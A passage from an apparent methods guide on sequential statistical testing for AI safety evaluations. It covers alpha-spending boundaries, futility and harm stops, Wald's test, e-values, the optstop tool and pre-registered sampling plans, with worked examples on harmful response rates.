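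Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a one-sided alpha of 0.025, and $z_\beta$ is 1.28 for 90% power. Detecting a fall in harmful responses from 10% to 6% takes 962 prompts per arm. Smaller improvements need many more prompts because the gap is squared in the denominator. Detecting a fall from 10% to 8% takes about 4,300 per arm.

Interim looks raise this number because they make the final threshold stricter. With four equally spaced looks, keeping the same power takes up to 983 prompts per arm under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, an increase of 2%, and up to 1,138 under Pocock's, an increase of 18%. A limit of 1,000 prompts per arm is enough for O'Brien and Fleming's boundary but gives only about 86% power under Pocock's.

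The evaluators must budget for the maximum sample size. The expected sample size is the average they would use if they repeated the evaluation many times, and it depends on the true effect. The table gives the expected sample size in prompts per arm, rounded to the nearest ten, for designs with 90% power to detect a four-point fall.

| True fall in harmful responses | Single test | O'Brien-Fleming, four looks | Pocock, four looks |
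|---|---|---|---|
| None | 962 | 980 | 1,120 |
| 4 points (10% to 6%) | 962 | 740 | 670 |
| 6 points (10% to 4%) | 962 | 530 | 390 |

Pocock's boundary requires a smaller sample on average if the effect is at least as large as hoped. If the effect may well be small or absent, O'Brien and Fleming's boundary requires a smaller sample on average, and its maximum sample size is also lower.

Most of the reduction in expected sample size comes from the first one or two interim looks. According to guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a single interim look reduces expected sample size by roughly 15%. Li, Cornelius and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive designs in critical care trials*, simulated two large hospital trials 10,000 times under several stopping rules. When the treatment worked, one interim look cut the expected sample size by about 12% to 27%, and nine looks by 27% to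 53%. The steepest drop came between one look and two.

### When the baseline rate is a guess

The formula also needs the original model's harmful response rate, which the evaluators may not know. If that rate is 20% and retraining lowers it to 16%, the gap is still four points, but a single test needs about 1,930 prompts per arm because the responses vary more.

Evaluators can deal with this by fixing the maximum information instead of the maximum number of prompts. In the running example, a single test has 90% power once the standard error of the observed gap falls to 1.23 percentage points, however many prompts that takes. Van Lancker, Betz and Rosenblum (2022), in *Combining Covariate Adjustment with Group Sequential, Information Adaptive Designs*, recommend such a design for trials and note that regulators generally accept it, because the sample size depends on the variability of the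 data and not on the estimated effect. With yes/no outcomes, the person who adjusts the sample size should see only the harmful response rate of both arms combined, so that the estimated effect can't influence the adjustment.

### Stopping for futility

When the intervention does not work, the expected sample size under each of these designs is almost the maximum, as the first row of the table shows. A futility stop lowers it by ending data collection once a positive result has become unlikely.

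One way to measure "unlikely" is conditional power, the probability of passing the final boundary given the data so far. If $Z_t$ is the current z statistic at information fraction $t$, $b$ the final boundary and $\theta$ the average final z under an assumed effect, then

$$\text{conditional power} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{t}\,Z_t + (1-t)\,\theta - b}{\sqrt{1-t}}\right).$$

Ciolino and colleagues report that trials typically stop when conditional power falls below 10% or 20%. Conditional power depends heavily on what the evaluators assume about the data still to come. Suppose that after 500 of 1,000 prompts per arm, the original model has given 50 harmful responses and the retrained model 48, and that the final boundary is 2.01. If the remaining prompts show the four-point fall the evaluators planned for, conditional power is 38% (ignoring the look at 750). If they continue the current trend,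 it is under 1%. The rule "stop if conditional power is below 20%" is therefore not enough to determine whether the evaluation should stop.

A 20% cut-off gives very different stopping rules under the two assumptions. If the current trend is assumed to continue, it stops every evaluation whose z is below 1.0 at the halfway point. That stops 84% of useless interventions, but also 9% of those that deliver the planned four points, about half of which would have succeeded. If the planned effect is assumed instead, it stops an evaluation only when the retrained model looks at least slightly worse than the original. That stops 37% of useless interventions and wrongly ends fewer than 1% of successful ones.

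Beta-spending lets evaluators choose the trade-off directly. Beta is the permitted Type II error, which is 10% in a design with 90% power. A function $\beta(t)$ sets how much of it futility stops may use by each look. The futility boundary $a_k$ is set so that, if the planned effect is real, the probability of first stopping for futility at look $k$ equals $\beta(t_k) - \beta(t_{k-1})$. If a single futility check at 500 prompts may use 2 percentage points of Type II error, the evaluation stops there when z is below 0.28. With 50 harmful responses against 48, z is 0.21, so the evaluators would stop.

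In SHINE, a trial of intensive glucose control after stroke, such a boundary made stopping easier at later looks. According to Ciolino and colleagues, the investigators would consider stopping for futility after about 500 patients only if the two-sided p-value was at least 0.949, meaning that outcomes in the two groups were nearly identical. By the fourth look, after about 1,100 patients, the threshold had fallen to 0.293. The investigators stopped the trial at that look, having enrolled 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients, with favourable outcomes in 20.5% of the intensive group and 21.6% of the standard group.

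Stopping for futility does not establish that an intervention has no effect. *Clinical trials with interim analyses* points out that an inadequate trial design can also lead to a futility stop. In an AI evaluation, a grader that misses half the harmful responses could make an effective safeguard look ineffective.

### Must the evaluators obey the rule?

A futility look cannot create false positives by itself, because stopping early without a positive result only removes chances to claim one. If designers commit to a binding futility rule, which the evaluators must obey, they can therefore lower the boundary for success and still keep the overall Type I error at alpha.

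Suppose an evaluation has a rule to stop for futility if z is below 1.0 at the halfway point, and otherwise tests for success once, at the end. If the rule is binding, the final threshold can drop from 1.96 to 1.85 while the Type I error rate stays at 2.5%, because stopping early prevents some false positives. Evaluators lose that protection if they see a z of 0.8 halfway through and continue anyway because they think the intervention deserves another chance. If they always ignored the rule, their Type I error rate would be 3.2%.

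With a non-binding rule, the threshold stays at 1.96, so the error rate is 2.5% if the evaluators ignore the futility rule and about 2.0% if they follow it. The evaluators give up a little power in return for the freedom to continue. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline written by an international council of regulators and drug companies, generally recommends non-binding rules, because the decision to stop may depend on information other than the main outcome.

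When evaluators calculate power, they should still assume that they will follow the rule, as the simulations in *Design Considerations for a Phase II Platform Trial in Major Depressive Disorder* do. Otherwise they will overstate their chance of detecting a real effect. They should also check whether their software treats the rule as binding. *Optimal futility stopping boundaries for binary endpoints* notes that some established designs for yes/no outcomes set their thresholds on that assumption, so anyone who departs from the rule tests at a higher alpha than the stated one.

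### The same trial under two designs

The HOVON87/NMSG18 trial, which compared two drug combinations in newly diagnosed myeloma patients, shows how much the choice of design matters. It measured the hazard ratio, which is the rate at which patients on the new combination relapsed or died divided by the rate on the old one, so values below 1 favour the new combination. The investigators planned for 668 patients and 377 events (relapses or deaths). They found a hazard ratio of 0.87, which was not significant (p = 0.12).

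Seefat, van der Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials*, re-analysed the data as though the investigators had planned interim looks at 33% and 67% of the events, with stopping boundaries for success and futility. No design would have stopped the trial at the first look, but the designs would have led to different decisions at the second.

| | O'Brien-Fleming | Pocock |
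|---|---|---|
| Patients required | 702 | 838 |
| Events required | 393 | 503 |
| Stop for success at second look | below 0.73 | below 0.78 |
| Stop for futility at second look | above 0.88 | above 0.85 |
| Observed hazard ratio at second look | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Decision | continue | stop for futility |

The two estimates are almost the same, so the difference in outcome comes mainly from the boundaries. Under O'Brien and Fleming's approach, the evaluation missed the futility boundary by 0.01 and would have continued to a final result that was still not significant.

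Pocock's approach is still not clearly better. Its second look came later in the trial, after 335 events, because it was set at 67% of a larger total. Stopping there would have saved 42 events' worth of follow-up compared with the original plan of 377, and Seefat and colleagues call the likely time saving modest. Enrolment would already have ended, so stopping would not have spared any patients from taking part. Similarly, when evaluators generate all the responses in one afternoon and then pay experts to grade them for weeks, a futility stop reduces the grading but not the number of prompts used.

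### A separate boundary for harm

A two-sided test uses the same boundary for harm as for success, with the sign reversed, so it guards poorly against an intervention that makes the model more harmful. With O'Brien-Fleming-like spending, evaluators could conclude harm after 250 prompts per arm only if z were −4.33 or lower. If the original model gave 25 harmful responses, the retrained model would have to give at least 62.

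A false alarm about harm usually causes only a delay while someone investigates, so the evaluators can set a separate alpha for harm and spend it earlier. With 2.5% for harm and Pocock-like spending, the first boundary is −2.37, and 44 harmful responses are enough to cross it. Stopping for harm never produces a claim of success, so it doesn't use any of the alpha reserved for that claim.

*Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* (Dworkin, Evans and colleagues, 2020) illustrates that a futility boundary will usually end a study before a mirrored harm boundary does. Stopping for futility may be enough for an intervention nobody uses yet, since the evaluators will drop it either way, but it can be a serious mistake for one already in use. Li and colleagues re-analysed NICE-SUGAR, a trial of intensive glucose control in 6,022 intensive-care patients that ended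 with a significant increase in deaths. Under an O'Brien-Fleming design with four interim looks, it would have stopped for futility after 4,817 patients. Doctors would have learned that the treatment was unlikely to prove better, but without definitive evidence that it was killing people, some would have kept using it. Evaluators of a filter that is already running should therefore continue past the futility boundary until they can also determine whether the filter does harm.

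Harm may also appear in an outcome other than the main one. The main outcome in the EARLY trial of an Alzheimer's drug was cognition, but the investigators ended the trial after 557 of 1,650 planned participants because of signs of liver damage. Dworkin and colleagues think it is hard to write formal rules for every such possibility and leave much to the judgement of an independent monitoring board. Evaluators of AI interventions can at least set boundaries for the side effects they can foresee, such as refusals of harmless requests.

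### Why early successes look too good

Evaluations that stop early for success tend to exaggerate the effect, even when the boundary is corrected for repeated looks. In the running example, the true fall is 4 points, but evaluations that cross Pocock's boundary at the first look, after about 285 prompts per arm, report an average fall of 6.8 points.

The evaluations that continue do not fully offset this. If chance inflates the early results, the evaluation stops and the exaggeration stays in the estimate, whereas unlucky early results are diluted by the data that follow. In Li and colleagues' simulations of one trial, the true odds ratio was 0.79, a 21% reduction in the odds of death. With nine interim looks, the average estimate under the group sequential designs was about 0.70, a 30% reduction. Futility stops bias the estimate in the opposite direction, because they preserve unlucky early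 results. The FDA adds that the bias extends to secondary outcomes correlated with the main one.

A repeated confidence interval replaces the usual 1.96 with the boundary for the current look. Suppose an evaluation with Pocock-like spending stops at 500 prompts per arm, with 50 harmful responses in the control arm and 29 in the intervention arm. The harmful response rate is 4.2 percentage points lower with the intervention, with a standard error of 1.7. The ordinary 95% interval for this reduction is 0.9 to 7.5 points. The repeated interval uses 2.37 and is wider, at 0.2 to 8.2 points. The probability that all the repeated intervals in an evaluation contain the true value is at least 95%, so they remain valid if the evaluators stop for some other reason or continue past a boundary. They are still centred on the exaggerated estimate.

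A median-unbiased estimate changes the central estimate of the fall, in this example from 4.2 points to 4.0. The usual method ranks the evaluation's possible outcomes by strength of evidence. A success at an earlier look counts as stronger than one at a later look, and within the same look a higher z counts as stronger. For each possible true fall, the method then calculates the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one. The estimate is the fall for which that probability is one half.

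Over many evaluations, such an estimate is too high as often as it is too low. This does not hold among evaluations that stop at the first look, where the method does not change the ordinary estimate. When an evaluation reports a dramatic early success, the true effect is still probably smaller than the estimate.

Under the E20 draft, investigators should plan adjusted estimates and intervals in advance. If more data arrive after the decision to stop, they should report two analyses, one of the interim data and one of all the data. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian stroke trial that crossed its stopping boundary with 174 patients and had enrolled 221 by the time it closed. The odds ratio changed little in this trial, from 2.24 to 2.28. AI evaluators will also have extra data if requests are still running at an interim look.

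### Harms too rare for the normal curve

All the boundaries so far assume that z is approximately normally distributed, which requires a reasonable number of harmful responses in each arm. For the most serious harms, there may be only a handful. If the original model gives 4 harmful responses in 1,000 and the retrained model gives none, z is 2.00, which passes 1.96. But if the models are equally safe, each harmful response is equally likely to come from either, so the probability that all four come from the original is about 1 in 16. The exact p-value is therefore 0.062, not the 0.023 that the normal curve gives. When the retrained model gives no harmful responses, the original must give at least six for the result to be significant at 0.025.

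*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* mentions that most designs assume normality, but that statisticians have also developed exact sequential tests. One such test schedules each interim analysis after a fixed number of harmful responses from both models combined. If the intervention has no effect, the number from the original model follows a binomial distribution with probability one half, so the false-positive rate of any stopping rule can be calculated exactly as a finite sum.

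The evaluators might check the results after 8 and 16 harmful responses, and declare an improvement if all of the first 8 came from the original model, or at least 13 of the 16. The Type I error is then 1.3%. They cannot use the rest of the 2.5% they are allowed, because relaxing either threshold by one response would raise the error above 3%. If the original model's rate of harmful responses is 0.2% and retraining halves it, reaching 16 harmful responses takes about 5,300 prompts per arm, and the test has only an 18% chance of detecting the improvement.

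Often the evaluators see no harmful responses at all. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of none in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper 95% confidence limit for the rate:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Finding no harmful responses in 1,000 prompts is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 1,000 on similar requests. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the evaluators need about 30,000 prompts with no failures. Repeated looks do not weaken this limit if the evaluators claim success only when there have been no failures, because a run with none after 30,000 prompts also had none at every earlier look. If they also allow a claim of success with one or two failures, they need an exact boundary that accounts for the looks.

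## How does alpha-spending compare with other sequential methods on AI models?

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's form of alpha-spending directly to AI models. They used stored answers from the Open VLM Leaderboard, which covers 31 benchmarks and 206 models that answer questions about images. Their experiments drew on six of those benchmarks, with about 14,400 questions in total. They replayed each evaluation as if it were running live, starting with 600 questions and adding 100 at a time, and used the gsDesign package to adjust for the repeated looks.

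Stopping as soon as the 95% interval around a model's score had narrowed to ±2.5 points saved 80% of the questions. Stopping when further questions barely narrowed the interval saved 44% and reduced precision by 0.132 points.

The interim looks contributed little to those savings. The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of questions, so a team that needed only ±2.5 points could have planned for about 2,900 questions from the start. Comparing two models is a better test of a sequential method, because evaluators do not know the size of the gap beforehand. Arviv and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs from the 50 best models. Pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed at most 40% of the questions, while pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of them.

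Arviv and colleagues also report that their method separated 76% of the pairs, against 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. That comparison favors the sequential method because it could continue to 14,400 questions when the gap was small. They acknowledge that a fixed test is more powerful for the same number of questions.

### May evaluators stop for any reason?

Arviv and colleagues write that "a user can stop for any reason" and the statistical guarantees will hold. This is true when the user stops early without making a claim, because such a stop, like a futility stop, cannot add a false positive.

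Evaluators can stop for any reason, but they are not free to extend the evaluation because the result was disappointing. The same paper lists a pre-specified number of looks among the method's assumptions. Suppose evaluators plan four looks with Pocock's threshold of 2.36, find nothing, and add four more looks of the same size at the same threshold. Their Type I error rises from 2.5% to about 3.6%. With sixteen extra looks, it passes 5%.

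The study also made no correction for multiple comparisons between models, a choice it describes as a simplification. Each comparison had its own 5% error rate, so if all 1,000 pairs had been tied, about 50 would still have produced a winner. A correction would reduce the savings, because each pair would need stronger evidence.

### Wald's test with two thresholds

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s for quality control. It needs no timetable of looks, because the evaluator updates the evidence after every observation. The evaluator chooses two specific hypotheses and multiplies together how much better one of them predicts each observation than the other:

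$$\Lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_1(X_i)}{p_0(X_i)}$$

Here $p_0(X_i)$ and $p_1(X_i)$ are the probabilities of the $i$-th observation under the null and alternative hypotheses. The evaluator rejects the null if $\Lambda_n$ reaches an upper threshold, stops without rejecting it if $\Lambda_n$ falls to a lower one, and otherwise collects another observation. For a Type I error rate of $\alpha$ and a Type II error rate of $\beta$, Wald's approximate upper and lower thresholds are $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ and $\beta/(1-\alpha)$.

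Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 5% of a retrained model's responses are harmful, and expects the true rate to be about 1%. The null hypothesis is a rate of 5% or more. A safe response has probability 0.99 if the rate is 1% and 0.95 if it is 5%, so each one multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Each harmful response multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. With an alpha of 5% and 90% power, Wald's thresholds are 18 and 0.105. Raising the upper threshold to $1/\alpha$, or 20, guarantees a Type I error rate of at most 5%.

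Starting from 1, the evidence reaches 20 after 73 safe responses in a row. A fixed test at the 5% level needs only 59, because a model with a 5% harm rate has just under a 5% chance of giving 59 safe responses in a row. In exchange for the extra 14 responses, the evaluator can continue after a failure. One harmful response cancels the gain from 39 safe ones, so an evaluation with a single failure can still succeed after 113 responses. The 59-response test fails as soon as one harmful response appears, and the evaluator may not extend the run to make up for it.

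Wald's test needs fewer responses on average than a fixed test with similar power. If the true harm rate is 1%, Wald's test with thresholds of 20 and 0.105 takes about 108 responses on average and succeeds 94% of the time. A fixed test needs 153 responses for 93% power, and succeeds if at most three are harmful. If the true rate is 5%, Wald's test stops after about 60 responses on average and wrongly indicates success 4.6% of the time.

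Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates as the sequential probability ratio test has a smaller expected sample size, as Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*. That result applies to the two harm rates the evaluator chose. If the true harm rate is 3%, the developer's claim is correct, but the test in this example confirms it only about 32% of the time, because harmful responses appear more often than they would at the 1% rate the evaluator assumed.

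*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) applies the same test to claims that a model cannot do something dangerous. The null hypothesis is that the model's success rate on the dangerous task is at or above a safety threshold. When the capability was absent, Wald's test gave the same guarantees as a fixed-sample test with up to 40% fewer trials on average.

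They also examined published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of a missing capability were underpowered for the policy claims based on them. For example, a model that fails all 20 attempts at a task may still have a success rate of up to 14%, using the same 95% limit as when evaluators see no harmful responses. Twenty failures therefore cannot support a claim that the rate is below 5%, and no stopping rule can make up for having too few trials.

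### Evidence as a bet

Wald's upper threshold can be kept without the lower one. The evaluator then never has to give up, and the Type I error still stays below alpha however long the evaluation runs. The reason is that the evidence has no tendency to grow when the null hypothesis is true. If exactly 5% of responses are harmful, the expected multiplier for the next response is

$$0.95 \times \frac{0.99}{0.95} + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 1.$$

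If the harm rate is above 5%, the expected multiplier is below 1. Statisticians call a measure of evidence an e-value if it is never negative and its expected value is at most 1 under the null. The running product of such multipliers, $M_n$, obeys an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939:

$$\Pr\left(M_n \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } n\right) \le \alpha$$

A gambling example shows why. A gambler enters a fair game with one dollar and leaves on reaching 20 dollars. Since the game is fair, the gambler's average wealth on leaving cannot exceed one dollar, so the chance of leaving with 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator likewise makes bets that are fair if the null hypothesis is true, so a large fortune is evidence that the null is false.

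A test with this property is anytime-valid, which means its error guarantee holds whenever the evaluator stops. The evaluator needs neither a planned maximum nor an information fraction, may check the evidence after every response, and may resume the evaluation weeks later by multiplying in new data. In the example above, the evaluator can therefore watch $M_n$ on a live dashboard and decide when to stop without losing the error guarantee, which would not be true of an ordinary z statistic.

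The evaluator still has to choose which harm rate to bet on. A bet on 0.1% instead of 1% reaches 20 after only 60 safe responses in a row, but one harmful response then cancels the gain from about 78 safe ones. A poor choice reduces power but does not affect the Type I error. Evaluators can adjust the bet as they learn about the model, as long as they fix each multiplier before seeing the response it applies to.

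The same reasoning produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with a stated probability. To construct one, the evaluator tests every possible harm rate at once and keeps those against which the evidence has never reached $1/\alpha$. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) built such sequences for benchmark scores and used earlier models' results to choose the most informative questions. Simple random sampling sometimes did better than their more elaborate selection rules.

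### Auditors who choose the next prompt

Alpha-spending adjusts for when evaluators look at the results, but it assumes that the results do not influence which data they collect. This assumption fails when people search for a model's weaknesses. For example, if a few chemistry questions produce bad answers, they ask more of them.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use e-values for such searches. Their main null hypothesis is that the system performs acceptably on every type of input that makes up at least a given share of use (5% in their experiments). At each step the auditor picks a type of input that looks weak, draws a case from it at random, and bets that the system will fail. If the system has no weak spots, none of these bets is favourable, whatever the auditor's strategy, so the Type I error stays below alpha even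 though the auditor uses earlier results to choose each case.

They tested the method on a language model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The required accuracy was 83%. The automated auditor was not given the categories, but it learned to draw more cases from those where the pipeline did worse.

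An auditor who tests for the right weakness can detect it quickly. If the auditor correctly suspects from the start that accuracy in one category is 58% rather than 83%, each error multiplies the evidence by 0.42/0.17, or about 2.5, and each correct answer multiplies it by about 0.7. The evidence then reaches 20 after roughly 20 cases on average. In experiments on science questions by Zhou and colleagues, an auditor who knew where the weakness had been planted needed a similar number, 15 to 25.

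An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues add a second null hypothesis, that the auditor will find a weakness within a chosen budget. The system passes the audit if this hypothesis is rejected. They prove that no valid test of this hypothesis can do better than chance before the budget runs out. In their experiments, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that did have a weakness. These passes were correct only in the sense that those auditors would not have found the weakness within the budget, so a developer would be wrong to report them as proof of safety.

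E-values also let evaluators choose prompts when comparing two models. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a language model to predict which prompts will reveal a clear preference, then reweight each human judgment by how much more or less likely its prompt was to be chosen. This controls the error rate even if the predictions are poor. With a sorting algorithm to decide which models to compare, the method produced rankings using about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget. Unlike Arviv and colleagues, they divide the permitted error among the comparisons, although they aim to balance ranking quality against the budget used.

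### What unlimited stopping costs

An e-value test needs extra samples because it guards against false positives even at sample sizes the evaluation will never reach. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, measured this effect on AI systems that control robots. They compared two systems at a time by whether each completed a task, which is the same statistical problem as comparing two models by whether each response is harmful.

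Snyder and colleagues' method, STEP, resembles alpha-spending. It divides alpha evenly over a maximum sample, so with an alpha of 5% and at most 500 trials per system, it spends 0.01 percentage points at each step. It calculates the boundaries for yes/no outcomes directly instead of using the normal approximation. Snyder and colleagues compared STEP with an e-value test in simulations covering 45 pairs of success rates. Both kept the Type I error below 5%, but the e-value test had noticeably less power when the two systems' success rates were only 10 percentage points apart.

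Their trials show the same pattern. The numbers are trials per system before each method found a difference, in one run of each comparison.

| Task | Success rates | STEP | E-value test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up a spill (real robot) | 40% and 82% | 14 | 13 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 119 | 192 |
| Stack cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 199 | 329 |

STEP needed about 40% fewer trials than the e-value test when the gap between the two rates was small, but the e-value test needed no extra trials when the gap was large. The retraining example has a small gap, with harm rates of 10% and 6%, so an evaluator who can set a realistic maximum number of trials should expect alpha-spending to need fewer.

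### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Many evaluators want to know how often a model does something, not whether it does it less often than another model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released a tool called optstop for this purpose. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how it works. Optstop is Bayesian. It combines the data with a prior distribution, which expresses what is plausible before any data arrive, and calculates a credible interval that contains the true score with a stated probability, 97% by default. Sampling stops when the interval is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points wide, or has stopped shrinking appreciably.

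The tool applies these rules to individual test items, which evaluators usually run several times, and to groups of items. It can stop repeating an item that keeps giving the same result and leave more of the budget for uncertain ones.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three types of scoring with low, medium and high performance. In each setting he ran the full evaluation of about 2,000 trials and recorded when the tool would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores from the shortened runs differed from the full ones by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. The full design was generous, repeating each of 200 items ten times, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that leaner evaluations will save less.

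Stopping early is most dangerous when the behaviour is rare, because a short run may miss it. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so it collects more data. The lowest score in the nine settings was about 5%, so none of them triggered this rule, but Pilditch tested it separately.

The rule applies only at the low end of the scale, so its effect on a safety evaluation depends on how responses are scored. If evaluators score a harmful response as 1 and a safe one as 0, a harm rate of 0.5% triggers the extra caution. If they score safe responses as 1, the same model scores 99.5% and the tool may stop early, although the rare failures are just as worrying.

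#### Why precision does not control false positives

A narrow interval can still miss the true value. In a simulation of the model that optstop uses for yes/no scores, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch therefore distinguishes optstop's guarantee about interval width from a guarantee about error rates. An evaluator who claimed a safety gain whenever such an interval excluded the original model's harm rate would have no guarantee that the rate of false claims stayed below alpha.

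With yes/no outcomes, the width rule can also stop testing while the observed harm rate is low by chance. A 97% interval narrows to 5 points after about 680 independent responses if the observed rate is 10%, but after about 360 if it is 5% and about 220 if it is 3%. Testing of a model whose true rate is 5% may therefore stop early because the model happened to give few harmful responses at the start.

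Bayesians answer the charge that their methods ignore repeated looks by pointing out that, given the prior and the data, the probability that the intervention works is the same whatever rule ended data collection. But that probability does not measure how often the procedure will approve interventions that have no effect. With a flat prior and a reasonably large sample, stopping when there is a 97.5% probability of improvement is almost the same as stopping when z exceeds 1.96. With four looks, the Type I error is again about 6.3%.

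Designers can correct this by raising the required probability. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs*, redesigned a trial of hydrocortisone for severe sepsis with two interim looks. To keep the Type I error at 2.5%, they had to require a probability of 98.9% at every look. This corresponds to a z of 2.29, Pocock's threshold for three looks, and the design spent alpha at almost the same pace as Pocock's. To get closer to O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, they required a higher probability early in the trial and a lower one later. In a version with four interim looks, this raised power from 80% to 83% with the same maximum sample size.

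### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What evaluators must fix in advance | Freedom to stop or extend | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-spending | Spending function and maximum sample | Looks can move for reasons unrelated to the results, but the maximum cannot grow because of them | Close to a single test if most alpha is left for the end |
| Wald's test | Two specific rates and both error rates | A look after every response, with no fixed maximum | Smallest average sample if one of the two rates is right, weak in between |
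| E-value test | Null hypothesis, alpha, and each bet before the response it covers | Evaluators can stop or continue at any time, for any reason | Lower for small effects |
| Optstop | Target width, probability level and prior | Stops when the estimate is precise or stable | No promised power or Type I error |

For a planned comparison of a retrained model with the original, alpha-spending is usually the best choice, because the evaluators know roughly how many prompts they can run and the improvement they hope for is often small. An e-value test is better when several teams will add data over months, or when auditors choose their prompts as they go. Optstop suits measuring a harm rate before anyone has a claim to test. If the evaluators then want to make a claim, they can test it on fresh prompts with a stated alpha.

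### Extending an evaluation that used alpha-spending

Since the 1990s, statisticians have developed adaptive designs, which let researchers change the rest of a clinical trial after seeing interim results. In *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, Brannath and Fischer (2026) proved that these designs are formally equivalent to tests built by multiplying e-values, so any test of one type can be rewritten as a test of the other.

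The link is the conditional error, which is conditional power calculated assuming the intervention has no effect. Suppose evaluators planned one test at 1,000 prompts per arm, with a one-sided alpha of 2.5%. After 500 prompts per arm, the original model has given 50 harmful responses and the retrained model 35, so z is 1.70. If retraining has no effect, the chance that z will end above 1.96 is 14.2%.

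The evaluators may replace the rest of the evaluation with any new test whose Type I error is at most 14.2%. For example, they could collect 1,000 more prompts per arm instead of 500 and test the new data alone, with a z threshold of 1.07. The overall Type I error rate stays at 2.5% even if they extended the evaluation because the interim result looked promising.

The interim e-value is the conditional error divided by alpha, which is 0.142/0.025, or about 5.7. Rejecting the null at the final test multiplies this by 1/0.142, giving exactly 40, or $1/\alpha$, while failing to reject it reduces the e-value to zero.

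This explains why the two approaches differ in power and freedom. A test whose evidence ends at either 40 or zero can use all of its alpha, but it leaves nothing to build on after a failure. Most e-value tests hold back part of the stake. If an evaluation ends with evidence of 12, short of 40, another team can continue from 12 with new prompts. Brannath and Fischer show that a test cannot use its whole alpha and also keep the option to continue.

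## What must a pre-registered sampling plan fix before the first result?

Suppose two teams evaluate the same retrained model and end with the same data, 1,000 prompts per arm and a z of 2.00. One team planned to test once, at the end. The other tested after every 250 prompts per arm and would have announced success as soon as z passed 1.96, which happened only at the last look. The risk of a false positive was 2.5% for the single test and 6.3% for the four looks, but a reader could not tell from the data which plan each team had followed.

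An error rate depends on the whole procedure, including what the evaluators would have done if the results had been different. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, argue that a guarantee such as a 5% false-alarm rate holds only if researchers collected, monitored and analysed the data in the way the method assumes. Pre-registration records the procedure before the results exist, so readers can distinguish between teams that planned different procedures. It also lets readers work out the true error rate of a bad procedure, though it doesn't fix the procedure.

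Some evidence from psychology suggests that such commitments matter. Patra and Jha cite a comparison in which 96% of standard articles reported support for their first hypothesis, against 44% of Registered Reports, which journals accept based on the study plan. The gap can't be attributed to the plan alone, because these journals also promise to publish null results.

A plan helps only if someone reads it. In *the preregistration halo*, Collins describes a paper that stated "All confirmatory tests, replications and analyses were preregistered". Collins checked the registered plan and found that it did not mention the analysis behind the claim in the paper's title. The reviewers had apparently not checked.

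### Thousands of defensible evaluations

People who experiment on AI models make many choices, and each extra run takes seconds and costs pennies. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) showed how far those choices can move a result. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to shift towards a number seen beforehand. Her 2,430 specifications combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers.

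Her anchoring index is zero when the anchor has no effect, and is typically between 0.3 and 0.6 in humans. Across the specifications, it ranged from strongly negative, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models and questions. But a researcher choosing among the results afterwards could pick three models from different families that all show human-like anchoring, and readers would mistake the selection for a robustness check. Even if no model anchored at all, about 61 of 2,430 tests at the 2.5% level would be significant by chance.

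Vaccaro proposes a registration template with fields for the choices specific to AI. A safety evaluation with interim looks needs those fields and several more.

### The claim, the models and the prompts

The plan starts with the null hypothesis, including its direction and any margin, and names one primary outcome. Retraining might lower the share of harmful responses, their average severity, or the share of prompts that produce a harmful response within five attempts. Evaluators who can choose among three such outcomes after seeing the results have up to a 7.3% chance of a false positive if the outcomes are independent, and somewhat less if they overlap. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) recommends writing the outcome as a formula over valid outputs and defining "valid".

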